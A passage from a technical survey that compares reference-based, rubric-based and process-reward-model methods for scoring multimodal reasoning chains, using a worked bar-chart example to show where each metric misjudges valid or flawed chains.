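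This second route to credit is what helps chain B. Neither yearly increase is in the gold chain, but both are consistent with it and lead to the right answer. GPT-4o should therefore accept all three steps. The scores, if it follows its instructions, are these:

| Chain | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (gold) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (valid) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C (misread) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

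B now scores higher than C but only half as high as A. Its remaining loss comes entirely from recall, because it never states either bar's height. If the judge rejected the two increases because it couldn't confirm them, B's score would fall back to 1/3.

C still has a precision of one third because its last step, "the rise is 30", matches the gold conclusion. GPT-4o is instructed to check a step's premises only if the step has no direct match, so a conclusion can earn credit even when it was derived from two false readings. Under Zhou and colleagues' rule for annotators, the same step would be wrong.

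The lenience that raises B's score can also hide errors in reading the image. Suppose a fourth chain uses 60 instead of 55 for the 2022 bar, so its steps are that sales rose by 20 in the first year and by 10 in the second, for a total rise of 30. If the annotations contain only the bars for 2021 and 2023, they don't contradict this chain. GPT-4o could then mark both false increases as "Reasonable", and the chain would score 1/2, the same as B. A reference description that included the 2022 bar would expose the error and reduce precision to 1/3. The content of the annotations matters because the printed prompt has places for the question, the chain, the answer and the annotations, but none for the image.

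A step can pass even when it directly contradicts the annotations. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model must say which of two dishes is healthier. The annotations describe the second dish as something like roasted chicken. The model QVQ-72B described it as roasted potatoes, yet all five of its scored steps passed. The annotators may have been the ones who misidentified the dish, but under the benchmark's rules the step should have failed. Another model described the same dish as fried food, possibly pancakes or waffles, and one of its six scored steps failed.

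Precision also rises when a model adds true but irrelevant observations. If chain C added seven true statements about the chart, such as its title and colours, and the judge accepted them all, eight of its ten steps would be correct. Its precision would rise from 1/3 to 0.8 and its F1 to 0.47, nearly the same as B's. Jiang and colleagues measure how much of a chain is relevant to the question, but this relevance rate doesn't affect F1.

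Precision and recall need separate columns because two models can have nearly the same F1 but differ in both. GPT-4o and Kimi k1.5, now-superseded models from early 2025 or before, had F1 scores of 64.0 and 64.2. Kimi's steps were more often correct (92.0% precision against 85.4%), while GPT-4o covered slightly more of the key steps (51.2% recall against 49.3%). Kimi's figures come from a sample of only 150 questions, so the small differences mean little.

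Low recall is harder to interpret. QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B, which write long chains, answered slightly more of the reasoning questions correctly than GPT-4o but had slightly lower recall. Jiang and colleagues conclude that long-chain models sometimes skip intermediate steps. But a model could also have used valid reasoning that the annotators hadn't listed, which would lower recall too. The differences are at most two percentage points.

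MME-CoT also reports precision separately for description steps and reasoning steps, which should show whether a model misreads images or reasons badly. GPT-4o's precision is 73.3% for description steps and 81.4% for reasoning steps, but 85.4% overall. Within one chain, overall precision can't be higher than both of its parts, so the discrepancy must come from how the benchmark averages over questions, some of which may have no description steps. The lower figure for descriptions is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o made more mistakes in reading images than in reasoning.

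### Rating the whole chain on ten attributes

VRC-Bench uses GPT-4o too, but its score doesn't come from counting matched steps. GPT-4o compares the whole candidate chain with the gold chain, rates it on ten attributes, and averages the ratings. *LlamaV-o1* adapts the attributes from ROSCOE, an earlier set of measures for text-only reasoning, by adding a reference. These are the main ones:

- Faithfulness is how closely the steps agree with the gold chain, on a scale from 1 to 10.
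- Informativeness is whether the chain includes all the critical information.
- Hallucination concerns invented or irrelevant content.
- Redundancy concerns repeated steps that add nothing.

Other attributes cover matters such as missing steps, common sense and how much of the gold chain's meaning the candidate includes.

*LlamaV-o1* argues for using references because scorers without them can give a high score to a chain that a small error has ruined. A reference makes such an error easier to notice, but averaging the ratings can still hide it in the final score. If all ten ratings run from 1 to 10, a chain with one rating of 1 and nine of 10 still scores 9.1.

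Chain C could benefit from this. Suppose the judge notices both false readings and gives C only 2 for faithfulness and 2 for hallucination. C is still concise, complete in form and free of repetition, so it might get 9 on each of the other eight attributes, for an average of 7.6. Chain B contains no error but departs from the gold chain, so it could get 5 on each of four attributes (faithfulness, informativeness, coverage and missing steps) and 9 on each of the other six, for an average of 7.4. These ratings are invented, but they show how the misread chain could score higher than chain B even though the judge caught its errors.

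Several attributes measure closeness to the gold chain in slightly different ways, so a chain that uses different steps can lose marks several times for the same difference. Averaging the attributes also lets strength in one offset weakness in another, so good style can make up for a misread bar in a chart even when the answer depends on that bar.

Precision has the same weakness because it is also an average. In one of MME-CoT's examples, a geometry solution by QVQ-72B has 18 correct steps out of 19, a precision of 0.95. Its precision would be the same whether the wrong step was a side remark or the one the answer depended on. A single fatal error also lowers precision less when the chain is longer.

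Using the lowest of the ten ratings instead of their average would lower chain C's score to 2, but it would do the same to a sound chain rated 2 for redundancy. Scoring both chains correctly requires knowing which faults undermine the answer, and an average of separate ratings doesn't contain that information.

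## When several chains are valid

A sound chain can differ from the gold chain in its method, its order, the size of its steps or the visual evidence it cites. These differences lower different parts of a reference-based score. The table applies strict one-to-one matching to six chains that answer the bar chart question without a false statement. In every row but the last, the gold chain is again chain A (sales were 40 in 2021 and 70 in 2023, so the rise is 30). The last row uses a gold chain that includes the statement that the two bars reach the lines marked 40 and 70.

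| Difference | Candidate chain | Precision | Recall | Matched steps in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another method | Chain B: 2022 exceeded 2021 by 15; 2023 exceeded 2022 by 15; the rise is 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Another order | Sales in 2023 were 70; sales in 2021 were 40; the rise is 30 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Merged steps | Sales rose from 40 in 2021 to 70 in 2023; the rise is 30 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Skipped step | Sales in 2021 were 40; the rise is 30 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
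| Finer steps | The first bar is for 2021; sales in 2021 were 40; the third bar is for 2023; sales in 2023 were 70; the rise is 70 − 40; the rise is 30 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other visual evidence | The number printed above the 2021 bar is 40; the number above the 2023 bar is 70; the rise is 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Looser scorers penalize valid chains less for differing from the reference. A matcher that compares meaning would probably accept the printed numbers in the last row. The judge in MME-CoT gives credit for sound steps that the annotators didn't list, and can match one sentence to two key steps. Using another method or skipping a step still lowers recall.

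Skipped steps are the hardest to judge. A reader can work out from 40 and 30 that the 2023 bar stands at 70, so the chain is easy to follow, but it doesn't show whether the model read that bar correctly. A scorer who penalizes the omission may reject a concise solution, while one who ignores it may overlook a misreading.

### Short chains on CRYSTAL

How to interpret these differences matters a great deal for CRYSTAL. Barrios and Jin report that 19 of 20 models have precision well above recall (0.925 and 0.479 for GPT-5). They call this cherry-picking, meaning that a model states a few safe steps and leaves out the rest.

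Besides Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall of 0.765, they cite commercial models that show the same gap but did not help write the references. A human annotator also checked 47 pairs of steps that the matcher had scored below its threshold and found no pair with the same meaning, so the matcher doesn't seem to miss many paraphrases.

However, the gap between precision and recall follows directly from the number of steps. With one-to-one matching, both scores have the same numerator, the number of matched pairs. Dividing one by the other gives:

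Precision / recall = reference steps / candidate steps

On any question with at least one match, precision is therefore higher than recall exactly when the candidate chain is shorter than the reference. The references average 11.6 steps. The 19 models with higher precision average between 1.3 and 10.6 steps, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model with higher recall, averages 17.1. A model that wrote only short, complete proofs would show the same gap that Barrios and Jin call cherry-picking.

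Recall also depends on length across the 20 models. Ranking them by number of steps gives almost the same order as ranking them by recall (rank correlation 0.99). Gemma3-4B, a small open model, answers only 28.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 58.0% for GPT-5, but it has slightly higher recall (0.506) and writes slightly more steps (5.7 against 5.3). This result would be hard to explain if recall mainly measured how much of the necessary reasoning a model had done.

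The instructions account for part of the difference in length. The published prompt for drafting references, written for photographs of everyday scenes, gives 15 to 20 items as typical. The prompt for the tested models calls for "enough steps to make the answer evident without filler". It also includes instructions to analyze the image silently and not to reveal internal reasoning. CRYSTAL therefore scores a brief justification written on request. Short chains are a reasonable response to this prompt, but all 20 models received it, so it doesn't explain why Gemini wrote so much more than GPT-5.

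Some reference steps contain no reasoning. In one puzzle, Anna follows a list of left and right turns on a map. Barrios and Jin print ten of the twelve reference steps, and all ten restate the instructions, the question or the answer format. A model could trace Anna's route correctly without including any of them. In a question about a bar chart, one reference step checks that the count "matches the expected answer value", which only a model that already knows the answer could do. The next step is "Return the numeric value." In an example about waxing a snowboard, the printed reference steps argue for option A, although the listed answer is B.

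Barrios and Jin illustrate cherry-picking with a geometry question about the shaded areas of three equal squares. Qwen3-VL-32B answers correctly in six steps, working out that each shaded area is a quarter of its square and concluding that the three are equal. The reference has 31 steps, including proofs that triangles are congruent, so recall is 0.194 and F1 is 0.324. In the question, the segments are given as meeting the sides at their midpoints. If the model read the three figures correctly, its argument is sound and leaves out only routine justification.

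A chain with serious errors scores far higher. Asked in how many years a country's savings exceeded their average, Gemma3-12B puts the average at 9.5% instead of 6.3%, reads the 2007 value as 13.5% instead of 5.6%, and gives the wrong answer. The chain's F1 is 0.857 because its eight steps cover all six reference steps. Barrios and Jin attribute its precision of 0.75 to the two numerical errors. But each reference step can match only one step in the chain, so even a flawless eight-step chain would have a precision of at most 0.75.

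These examples don't rule out that the models skip necessary steps. GPT-5 gets 42% of the questions wrong, and some of those chains must be missing one. The average recall combines right and wrong answers, so it can't separate these chains from concise solutions. The references may also omit valid paths, as Barrios and Jin concede. On the present evidence, low recall on CRYSTAL is mainly a sign of short chains.

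### Order on CRYSTAL

The claim that models reason in a disordered way is even weaker. Among the models with the highest Match F1, none keeps more than 60% of its matched steps in the reference order. Barrios and Jin also report a normalized Kendall's tau, the share of step pairs that are in the same order as in the reference. GPT-5-mini scores 0.586, and random order would give 0.5.

A sound chain can score this low. Suppose a solver makes six independent observations and then draws a conclusion. The conclusion has to come last, but the observations can come in any of 720 orders. If the solver picks one of these at random, the largest set of steps that follow the reference order, consecutive or not, averages 4.14 out of 7, or 59%. GPT-5-mini, with about seven matched steps per question, keeps 56% of them in order, close to what harmless reordering alone would produce.

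The way the pipeline orders its references makes this explanation more plausible. The first round's order follows the logic of the question, and later rounds stay as close as possible to the previous round's order. Some steps must come before others, such as identifying an object before counting instances of it, but the rest could be arranged in many other ways.

### Evidence that would settle it

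The most direct test would be to score human solutions. Several people could solve a sample of the questions without seeing the references, and others could check that their solutions were sound. If these solutions also had a recall of about 0.5, the references would include more than a good solution needs. If their recall were close to 1, the models' low recall would suggest that the models leave out necessary steps.

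Annotators could also take chains that contain no false step and reach the right answer, and label each reference step the matcher didn't find as necessary and missing, implied by something the model wrote, or unnecessary. The human check on CRYSTAL doesn't show which label applies, because its annotator compared pairs of steps for meaning and didn't judge whether a solution needed them.

A third test could have an editor divide GPT-5's five-step chains into ten or twelve steps without adding any information. A large rise in recall would show that the score depends heavily on step size. To make it possible to score the order of steps, annotators would have to mark which steps depend on which, so that a scorer could penalize only conclusions that come before their evidence.

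### Scoring against the best of several methods

MME-CoT lists alternative solution methods and measures a chain's recall against the one it matches best. Jiang and colleagues choose that method by total recall and use it to report recall for both description steps and reasoning steps, so a chain can't get credit for observations from one method and conclusions from another.

Suppose the annotators list chain B beside chain A. All three of B's steps now match a listed method, so its precision and recall are both 1, and its F1 rises from 1/2 to 1. Listing B also helps catch errors. In the earlier chain where the 2022 bar was misread as 60, the increases are 20 and 10. These conflict with B's two increases of 15, so that chain's F1 should fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

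A chain that uses a third valid method still loses marks. Suppose the chart has horizontal lines 10 apart, and a model reasons in three steps: the 2023 bar ends three lines above the 2021 bar; the lines are 10 apart; the rise is 30. Only the last step is in A or B, so recall is 1/3. Even if the judge accepts the other two steps as sound, F1 is 1/2, the same as B's earlier score.

Listing every complete chain also becomes impractical for longer problems. If a question compares five companies, and a solver can work out each company's rise in two ways, there are 2⁵ = 32 complete chains, more than annotators are likely to write.

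### Three reference chains from one model

*Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides alternative chains on a larger scale. Its benchmark, MMRB, has 4,750 questions with an average of about six images each. GPT-4o wrote three different solutions from the images, the question and the answer. Seventeen annotators then spent about 200 hours correcting the solutions. They changed at least one step in about a quarter of the samples and also corrected 355 wrong answers from the source datasets.

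MMRB has an average of three reference chains per question, but Cheng and colleagues report an average of only 1.93 distinct solutions. The figure of three comes from dividing the 14.5 reference steps per question (68,882 in total) by the average chain length of 4.83 steps. Roughly a third of the chains therefore seem to repeat another solution to the same question. Asking one model for several answers is an easy way to get more text, but it produces less variety than the number of chains suggests.

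The chains may also share a style. GPT-4o had to label each step with one of six types, such as task understanding, information grounding (finding a fact in the images) or arithmetic. In all eight published examples, the chain opens by restating the task. A rationale that starts with the images would not match this step, which makes up about a fifth of an average chain. If all three references open this way, choosing the closest one doesn't help. To count as a match, a candidate sentence must also perform the same type of operation as the reference step, so a model that divides its reasoning differently can score lower.

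The score for one reference chain is the share of its steps that a language model, Qwen3-32B, finds in the candidate's text. Cheng and colleagues call this "precision", although most other benchmarks call it recall. The final score is the highest of the three scores. Chain B would score 1 if it were among the references, as under MME-CoT. But the formula doesn't count the candidate's other statements, so extra steps don't lower the score even when they are wrong. A model could write all of chain B, add three misreadings of the chart, and still score 1.

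GPT-4o wrote the references, which may have affected some of the 2025 results. GPT-4o had a higher process score than OpenAI's o1 (83.7% against 79.3%), although o1 answered more questions correctly when told to reason step by step (73.4% against 64.0%). Familiar phrasing may have helped GPT-4o, or o1 may have written out less of its working. Phrasing can't fully explain the scores, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than both, at 89.8%.

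### Reasoning graphs

A graph can represent many combinations of methods without listing each complete chain. *Seeing is Not Reasoning* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses one in MVPBench, a benchmark of 1,211 problems about physical situations shown in images. The graph's nodes are the key steps, and its arrows show the flow of the reasoning. In the question about five companies, each company would need one fork with two routes that meet again at the company's rise, so five forks would cover all 32 chains.

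The scorer turns the candidate chain into a sequence of arrows and calculates three figures:

- Path validity is the share of the candidate's arrows that are also in the graph.
- Path coverage is the length of the longest matching stretch, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The match score is the harmonic mean of the two.

If the graph contains both A and B, chain B's two arrows (from the first increase to the second, and from there to the total) are valid, and its match score is 1. The chain that counts lines on the chart reaches the same conclusion, but neither of its arrows is in the graph, so its path validity is 0. A third method therefore scores even lower here than when a scorer counts matching steps.

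Whether order matters depends on what the arrows mean. If they follow the order in which the annotator wrote the steps, a model that reads the 2023 bar first has no valid arrows, although its reasoning is the same as chain A's. If they show only which steps depend on which, each reading has an arrow to the rise, and the order of the readings doesn't matter. The scorer then has to extract dependencies from the candidate too, because linking each step to the next would add an arrow between the two readings, even in chain A. The description of MVPBench fits either meaning.

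A further adjustment makes the score less suitable for judging a single rationale. Dong and colleagues want to measure whether a model can produce diverse solutions, so they compare the number of routes it gives with the number in the reference. Finding several routes may be useful, but one sound route is enough to justify an answer. If chain B is the model's only solution and the graph contains two, the adjustment halves its path validity. The printed formula increases coverage instead, multiplying it by exp(α/2), which is greater than 1 for any positive α.

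The published results also suggest that matching paths is a poor substitute for checking steps. Given a single image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o had similar match scores (67.9 and 69.5), but 52.4% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's steps were correct, compared with 63.3% of GPT-4o's. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a higher match score than OpenAI's o3 (74.3 against 71.6), but a much lower share of correct steps (57.2% against 75.3%). Dong and colleagues conclude that diverse reasoning doesn't guarantee accurate reasoning. A simpler possibility is that a model can follow the expected outline while getting the details wrong.

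### How far a chain gets

*AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one reference sequence but is meant not to penalize concise chains. Its 1,420 questions test how well models choose when to use tools, such as zooming in on an image. GPT-5 drafted the key steps and people verified them. GPT-5 also judges which steps appear in a model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as how far the reasoning progresses along the key steps, with no penalty for skipped or compressed ones.

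Read literally, this means finding the furthest key step that the chain reaches and dividing its position by the total number of steps. Chain B reaches the last step of A ("the rise is 30"), so it scores 3/3 = 1. The chain that counts lines also scores 1, even though nobody listed its method. But chain C scores 1 too, although it misreads both bars. If the last key step is the answer, any chain that ends correctly gets full marks, and the score adds nothing to a check of the answer.

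The printed formula suggests a much stricter rule. It multiplies together a 0 or 1 for each key step, starting from the first, so a single missing step makes the product 0. The intended score is presumably the number of key steps found before the first gap, divided by the total number of key steps. Under this rule, chain B would get the lowest possible score, 0, because it lacks the first key step of A, whereas the description would give it the highest possible score.

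The nine open models with published coverage scores range only from 72.6% to 84.8%. Zhang and colleagues find that accuracy is more closely related to coverage than to a model's skill at choosing when to use tools. Either rule would produce some of this relationship automatically if the final key step is the right answer.

### Counting essential propositions

Another remedy is to divide the reference into propositions, or single claims, and check which of them the candidate contains or implies. How a model groups the claims into sentences then doesn't affect the score. "Sales rose from 40 in 2021 to 70 in 2023" contains two of chain A's propositions and gets credit for both. A scorer can combine this check with an alignment of the steps, which shows where a chain departs from the reference.

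It is hard to decide which propositions are essential. If the list contains everything in chain A, chain B still loses marks for not stating the heights of the two bars. To be fair to every method, the list should contain only what all sound solutions share. Chains A and B share only the answer, that the rise is 30. Chain C also contains that answer, so scoring with a list short enough to accept B no longer detects that C misread the bars.

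## Scoring each step by a rubric or a trained scorer

A reference-free scorer has no list of required steps, so chain B can't lose marks for leaving out the bar heights in chain A. The scorer checks whether each step is correct using the question, the earlier steps and, in most multimodal versions, the image. Some methods use a judge with a written rubric, and others use a trained step scorer, usually called a process reward model. Both have to detect chain C's two misread bars without a gold chain for comparison.

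### Rubrics for text-only reasoning

Golovneva and colleagues introduced ROSCOE in 2022, and Prasad and colleagues introduced ReCEval in 2023. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *New Evaluation, Library, and Analysis of Step-by-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe both as reference-free measures of similarity, informativeness and correctness among the steps of a chain. A step is informative if it adds something the earlier steps didn't. Chain C would probably do well on these measures, since its steps are on topic, each adds something, and the conclusion follows.

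ROSCOE and ReCEval depend on chains that people have annotated. Hao and colleagues wanted a scorer that adapts to a new subject without that work, and built AutoRace, which writes its own criteria:

1. A language model answers questions from a dataset, and AutoRace keeps four chains that end in a wrong answer. Each must contain a mistake somewhere, provided the recorded answer is right.
2. GPT-4 compares each of these chains with a gold chain and points out the mistake.
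3. GPT-4 condenses the mistakes into a list of criteria for the subject.
4. GPT-4 checks new chains against the list, without a gold chain, and passes or fails each one.

The gold chains help only in the second step, so a new chain can take any route as long as it avoids the listed mistakes. GPT-4 may be unable to solve a question but still recognize a mistake when given the solution. SocREval, an earlier method, instead has GPT-4 write its own gold chain for every question it scores.

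AutoRace draws all its criteria from chains with wrong answers, yet it flagged 70.4% of the faulty chains that reached the right answer. For questions about charts, the criteria would surely include misreading a bar, but a judge that reads only text couldn't apply that criterion to chain C.

### MiCEval's rubric for descriptions and reasoning

Zhou and colleagues designed MiCEval to score both kinds of step. They illustrate the need for it with a question about which of two pairs of magnets has the stronger force. One chain claims that two north poles face each other and attract. The other correctly reasons that the distances are equal and the magnets in the second pair are larger. ReCEval scored the wrong chain higher, 0.11 to 0.06. So did CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, by 0.27 to 0.26. MiCEval gave the wrong chain 0 and the right one 1. Zhou and colleagues chose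 the example, so it shows only that such errors can happen.

MiCEval treats each sentence as a step. A multimodal judge receives the image, the question and the chain up to the current step, and first decides whether the step describes or reasons. It then rates the step on the qualities that apply to that type:

- For a description step, correctness means that the step agrees with the image. Relevance means that it concerns the image or helps to answer the question.
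- For a reasoning step, correctness means that the step follows from the facts and the previous steps. Relevance means that it contributes to the answer, and informativeness that it doesn't repeat earlier steps.

The scores combine by geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers:

Description step = (correctness × relevance)^(1/2)

Reasoning step = (correctness × relevance × informativeness)^(1/3)

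Chain of n steps = (product of all step scores)^(1/n)

Suppose the judge detects both misreadings in chain C and gives each 0.2 for correctness and everything else 1. The first two steps then score (0.2 × 1)^(1/2) = 0.45 each, the conclusion scores 1, and the chain scores 0.58. If the judge misses the misreadings, the chain scores 1. A judge that reads the chart correctly also gives chain B a score of 1, even though nobody has listed its method.

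The conclusion kept its full score here because 30 follows from 45 and 75. If the judge followed the annotators' rule that a step built on an error is also wrong, and gave the conclusion 0.2 for correctness too, the chain's score would fall to 0.49.

A single zero sets the whole chain to zero. If the judge gave one misreading 0 for correctness, chain C would score 0, while a plain average of its step scores could still be 2/3. Zeroing the chain suits a rationale whose answer depends on every step. But relevance and informativeness can also be zero. Suppose a model writes chain B and adds, "So sales rose by 30 in total." If the judge gives this repetition 0 for informativeness, the sound chain scores 0, the same as a chain with a fatal misreading.

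Faults that score above zero still affect a chain's score less as the chain gets longer. One description step with a correctness of 0.2 lowers the score of an otherwise perfect three-step chain to 0.76, but lowers that of a 20-step chain only to 0.96.

The rubric also depends on classifying each step's type correctly. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which classified 87% of the steps correctly on their harder questions. Chain B's first step, that 2022 exceeded 2021 by 15, is hard to classify because it both reads two bars and compares them. A judge that treats it as pure reasoning might mark it as unsupported by any earlier step. The annotators could label a step as both description and reasoning, but the printed formula doesn't cover such steps.

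Zhou and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which gives every step both a description score and a reasoning score and takes their geometric mean. Steps no longer have to be classified by type, but a misreading can be penalized less. If the judge finds nothing wrong with the logic of "sales in 2021 were 45", the perfect reasoning score partly offsets the poor description score, and chain C's score rises from 0.58 to 0.76. This version still agreed slightly better with human labels when GPT-4o was the judge.

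### Learning from how often a step leads to the answer

A process reward model learns from examples of right and wrong steps. People labelled about 800,000 steps for PRM800K, an early text-only dataset, which took a lot of time and skilled annotators. Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematics problems, computes the labels instead. A model continues the solution from a given step many times, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer.

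Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, applied this to questions with images. They sampled four solutions per question and divided each into at most 12 steps. For every step, a model wrote 16 continuations from that point:

Success rate = continuations that reach the right answer / 16

A step counts as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. The dataset has about 2 million labelled steps, and roughly 10% of them count as incorrect.

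In training, VisualPRM receives the image, the question and the first step, and predicts "+" or "−". It then receives each later step in turn and predicts again. When it scores a new chain, each step's score is the probability it assigns to "+", and the chain's score is the average over all steps. VisualPRM needs the correct answer only to create the training labels.

These labels don't depend on which route a continuation takes, as long as it reaches the right answer. After "sales in 2022 exceeded 2021 by 15", a competent model can find the second increase and add the two, so chain B's first step gets a positive label. A step that counts the chart's horizontal lines also gets a positive label.

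A positive label doesn't show that the step is true either. After the false step "sales in 2021 were 45", a continuation can still reach the correct answer, 30, by rereading the bar as 40 or by also reading the 2023 bar 5 too high. One success in 16 continuations is enough for a positive label. If the next step is "sales in 2023 were 75", which is also false, almost every continuation will subtract 45 from 75 and get 30, so the step's success rate will be close to 1, the same as for a correct step.

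Wang and colleagues also tried judging a step by whether it raises the success rate from the previous step. Under this rule, chain C's second misreading would probably count as progress, because it makes the right answer much more likely. Scorers trained this way did worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in the success rates.

Chance successes matter even when errors don't cancel. If 5% of continuations recover from a wrong step, the probability that at least one of 16 recovers is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. If 10% recover, it is 81%. A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts.

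The same arithmetic causes false rejections. Suppose a step is sound but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations solve it. There is a 44% chance that all 16 fail and the step gets a negative label. The label reflects both whether the step is sound and how well the model can finish the problem. *StructReward* (2026) also notes that process labels depend on the model that writes the continuations.

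One of VisualPRM's training examples shows how odd individual labels can be. The question asks for the date mentioned in a letter, and the solution gives "11/20". The sentence that announces the search for a date has 1 success in 16, and the step that finds "11/20" in the text has 9. The final answer has none, so it counts as wrong even though the step supporting it counts as right. The recorded answer must be a different date or the same date in another form.

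A model can be trained on some wrong labels without reproducing them in its scores. Most misread bars lead to a wrong answer, so a model trained on many charts could learn that such readings are false and give chain C a lower score, even though chain C's own labels would all be positive. The size of this effect depends on how common the false labels are.

### Removing unreliable labels

Requiring more successful continuations, an obvious remedy for chance successes, made VisualPRM slightly worse in a test by Wang and colleagues. When they raised the cutoff to a quarter of the continuations, its score against human step labels fell from 62.0 to 60.2.

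Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, looked more closely at a later version of the same data, with 3.17 million steps. Only 3.6% of these steps have negative labels, and only 7.7% of the solutions contain both kinds of label. They trained scorers on three selections, each a quarter of the data:

| Selection | Steps with a negative label | Average success rate |
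|---|---|---|
| Random solutions | 3.6% | 0.86 |
| Solutions with the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 |
| Solutions with both kinds of label first, then random ones | 11.0% | 0.72 |

The third selection produced the best scorer and the random one the worst. Including more wrong steps evidently helps, but the second selection had the most and still produced a worse scorer than the third. Li and colleagues argue that this is because many of its positive labels belong to wrong steps from which a few continuations recovered by accident, for example by correcting the mistake later.

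They therefore rank solutions by how evenly each one's steps are split between positive and negative labels, and by the average success rate of its positive steps. A scorer trained on the top-ranked tenth of solutions performed as well as one trained on all of them.

This is consistent with the failure of the stricter cutoff, because the two remedies treat doubtful steps differently. A higher cutoff relabels them all as wrong, including sound steps in hard problems, while Li and colleagues mostly leave out solutions that contain doubtful steps. Their method would keep chain C's second misreading if the rest of the solution ranked well, because a success rate near 1 looks reliable.

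*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two models instead. In its example, the difference between two perfect squares is 133, and the solution so far contains the false claim that 133 = 13 × 10. A weak model continues from there and gets a wrong answer. A strong one finds that the resulting numbers aren't whole, tries 19 × 7, and reaches the right answer of 205. The false claim would get a positive label from the strong model because that model corrects the error and still reaches the right answer.

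Athena keeps a label only if a weak and a strong model agree on it. In a trial on 50 text-only questions from PRM800K, the weak model's labels matched the human ones for 78.2% of steps and the strong model's for 83.4%. Where the two models agreed, their labels matched the human ones for 94.1% of steps. These figures imply that the filter discarded about 30% of the steps, since one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree. The discarded steps are probably the harder ones, which would partly explain why the remaining labels are more accurate.

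The Athena team also converted multiple-choice questions into open ones, which removes most lucky guesses. Neither measure would catch chain C, because a weak model and a strong model can both subtract when given bar values of 45 and 75, and they would agree that the step is correct.

### Labels written by a judge

A judge model can label steps by reading them. This avoids errors that cancel, because the judge can reject "45" however the continuations turn out. In *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained their scorer on both kinds of label, with 100,000 examples of each. GPT-4o rated each step as good, neutral or bad, where neutral means relevant but with minor flaws or gaps.

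Good steps then count as correct whatever the final answer, while neutral steps count as correct only if that answer is right. This is a sensible way to use a known answer when the judge is unsure, but it favours chain C. GPT-4o would have to rate the misread bar as bad to produce a negative label, because a neutral rating for a minor flaw would still count as correct. In a chain with a wrong answer, the same misreading would get a negative label even if GPT-4o rated it neutral.

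A judge labeling the steps misses a misreading if it also misreads the picture, whereas continuations miss one when the final answer is still correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarizes comparisons of the two methods and reports that automatic labels can still be less reliable than labels from judges or people, and that keeping only labels on which several sources agree can help.

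Trained scorers also differ in how they treat the steps after the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the training target as the position of the first wrong step. VisualPRM is trained on every step, which worked slightly better than stopping at the first error.

Some newer scorers explain their verdicts. Ghasemlou's *Auditable Step Verification for Vision-Language Reasoning* presents VisualSPARK, which writes a justification before it labels a step correct or incorrect. A person could see from the justification whether the scorer had read the 2021 bar as 40 or accepted 45. But VisualSPARK was trained on continuation-based labels, so its training data can contain the same false positives, and a fluent justification doesn't remove them.

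### Rejecting steps on which judges disagree

Prompting several judges avoids the need for training, but averaging their scores can hide a serious objection because two high scores outweigh one low one. Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *A Nash Equilibrium Framework For Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, use disagreement among the judges as a reason to reject a step.

They prompt one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in three ways. The visual judge asks whether the image supports the step, the logical judge whether it follows from earlier steps, and the contextual judge whether it stays on the question. Each gives a score ŝ between 0 and 1 without seeing the others. A calculation then treats the judges as players in a game, in which each reports a revised score s and receives the payoff

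−(s − average of the other reported scores)² − λ(s − ŝ)²

The first term rewards agreement and the second rewards staying close to the original score. A larger λ makes a judge harder to move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of scores from which no player gains by changing only its own. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives

s = (average of the others + λŝ) / (1 + λ)

This gives three equations that a program can solve directly. Sinha and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. They accept a step if the revised scores have a mean above 0.6 and a dispersion (the average distance from that mean) below 0.1. The table applies these settings to invented scores.

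| Step | Visual, logical and contextual scores | Plain average | Revised mean | Dispersion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain C's "sales in 2021 were 45", misreading noticed | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.14 | Rejected |
| The same step, misreading overlooked | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | Accepted |
| Chain B's "2022 exceeded 2021 by 15", mistaken for a digression | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.12 | Rejected |

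The method was built for cases like the first row. The plain average of 0.67 would pass a cutoff of 0.6, but the visual judge's low score makes the scores too dispersed, so the step is rejected. In the third row, the same rule rejects a sound step because the contextual judge rates the 2022 bar as unnecessary. Disagreement shows only that at least one judge gave the step a low score, which may be wrong.

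The second row is probably the more serious problem. All three judges are the same small model with different prompts, and in the experiments that model also writes the steps. If it misreads a bar when solving the problem, it may well misread it again as the visual judge, and the scores will then agree.

The game adds less than its name suggests. If every judge has the same λ, the mean doesn't change and each score's distance from it shrinks by the factor λ/(λ + 1.5), so testing the revised dispersion is equivalent to testing the original dispersion with a different cutoff. With the unequal values that Sinha and colleagues chose, the equilibrium also gives the visual judge more weight, which lowers the mean in the first row from 0.67 to 0.62.

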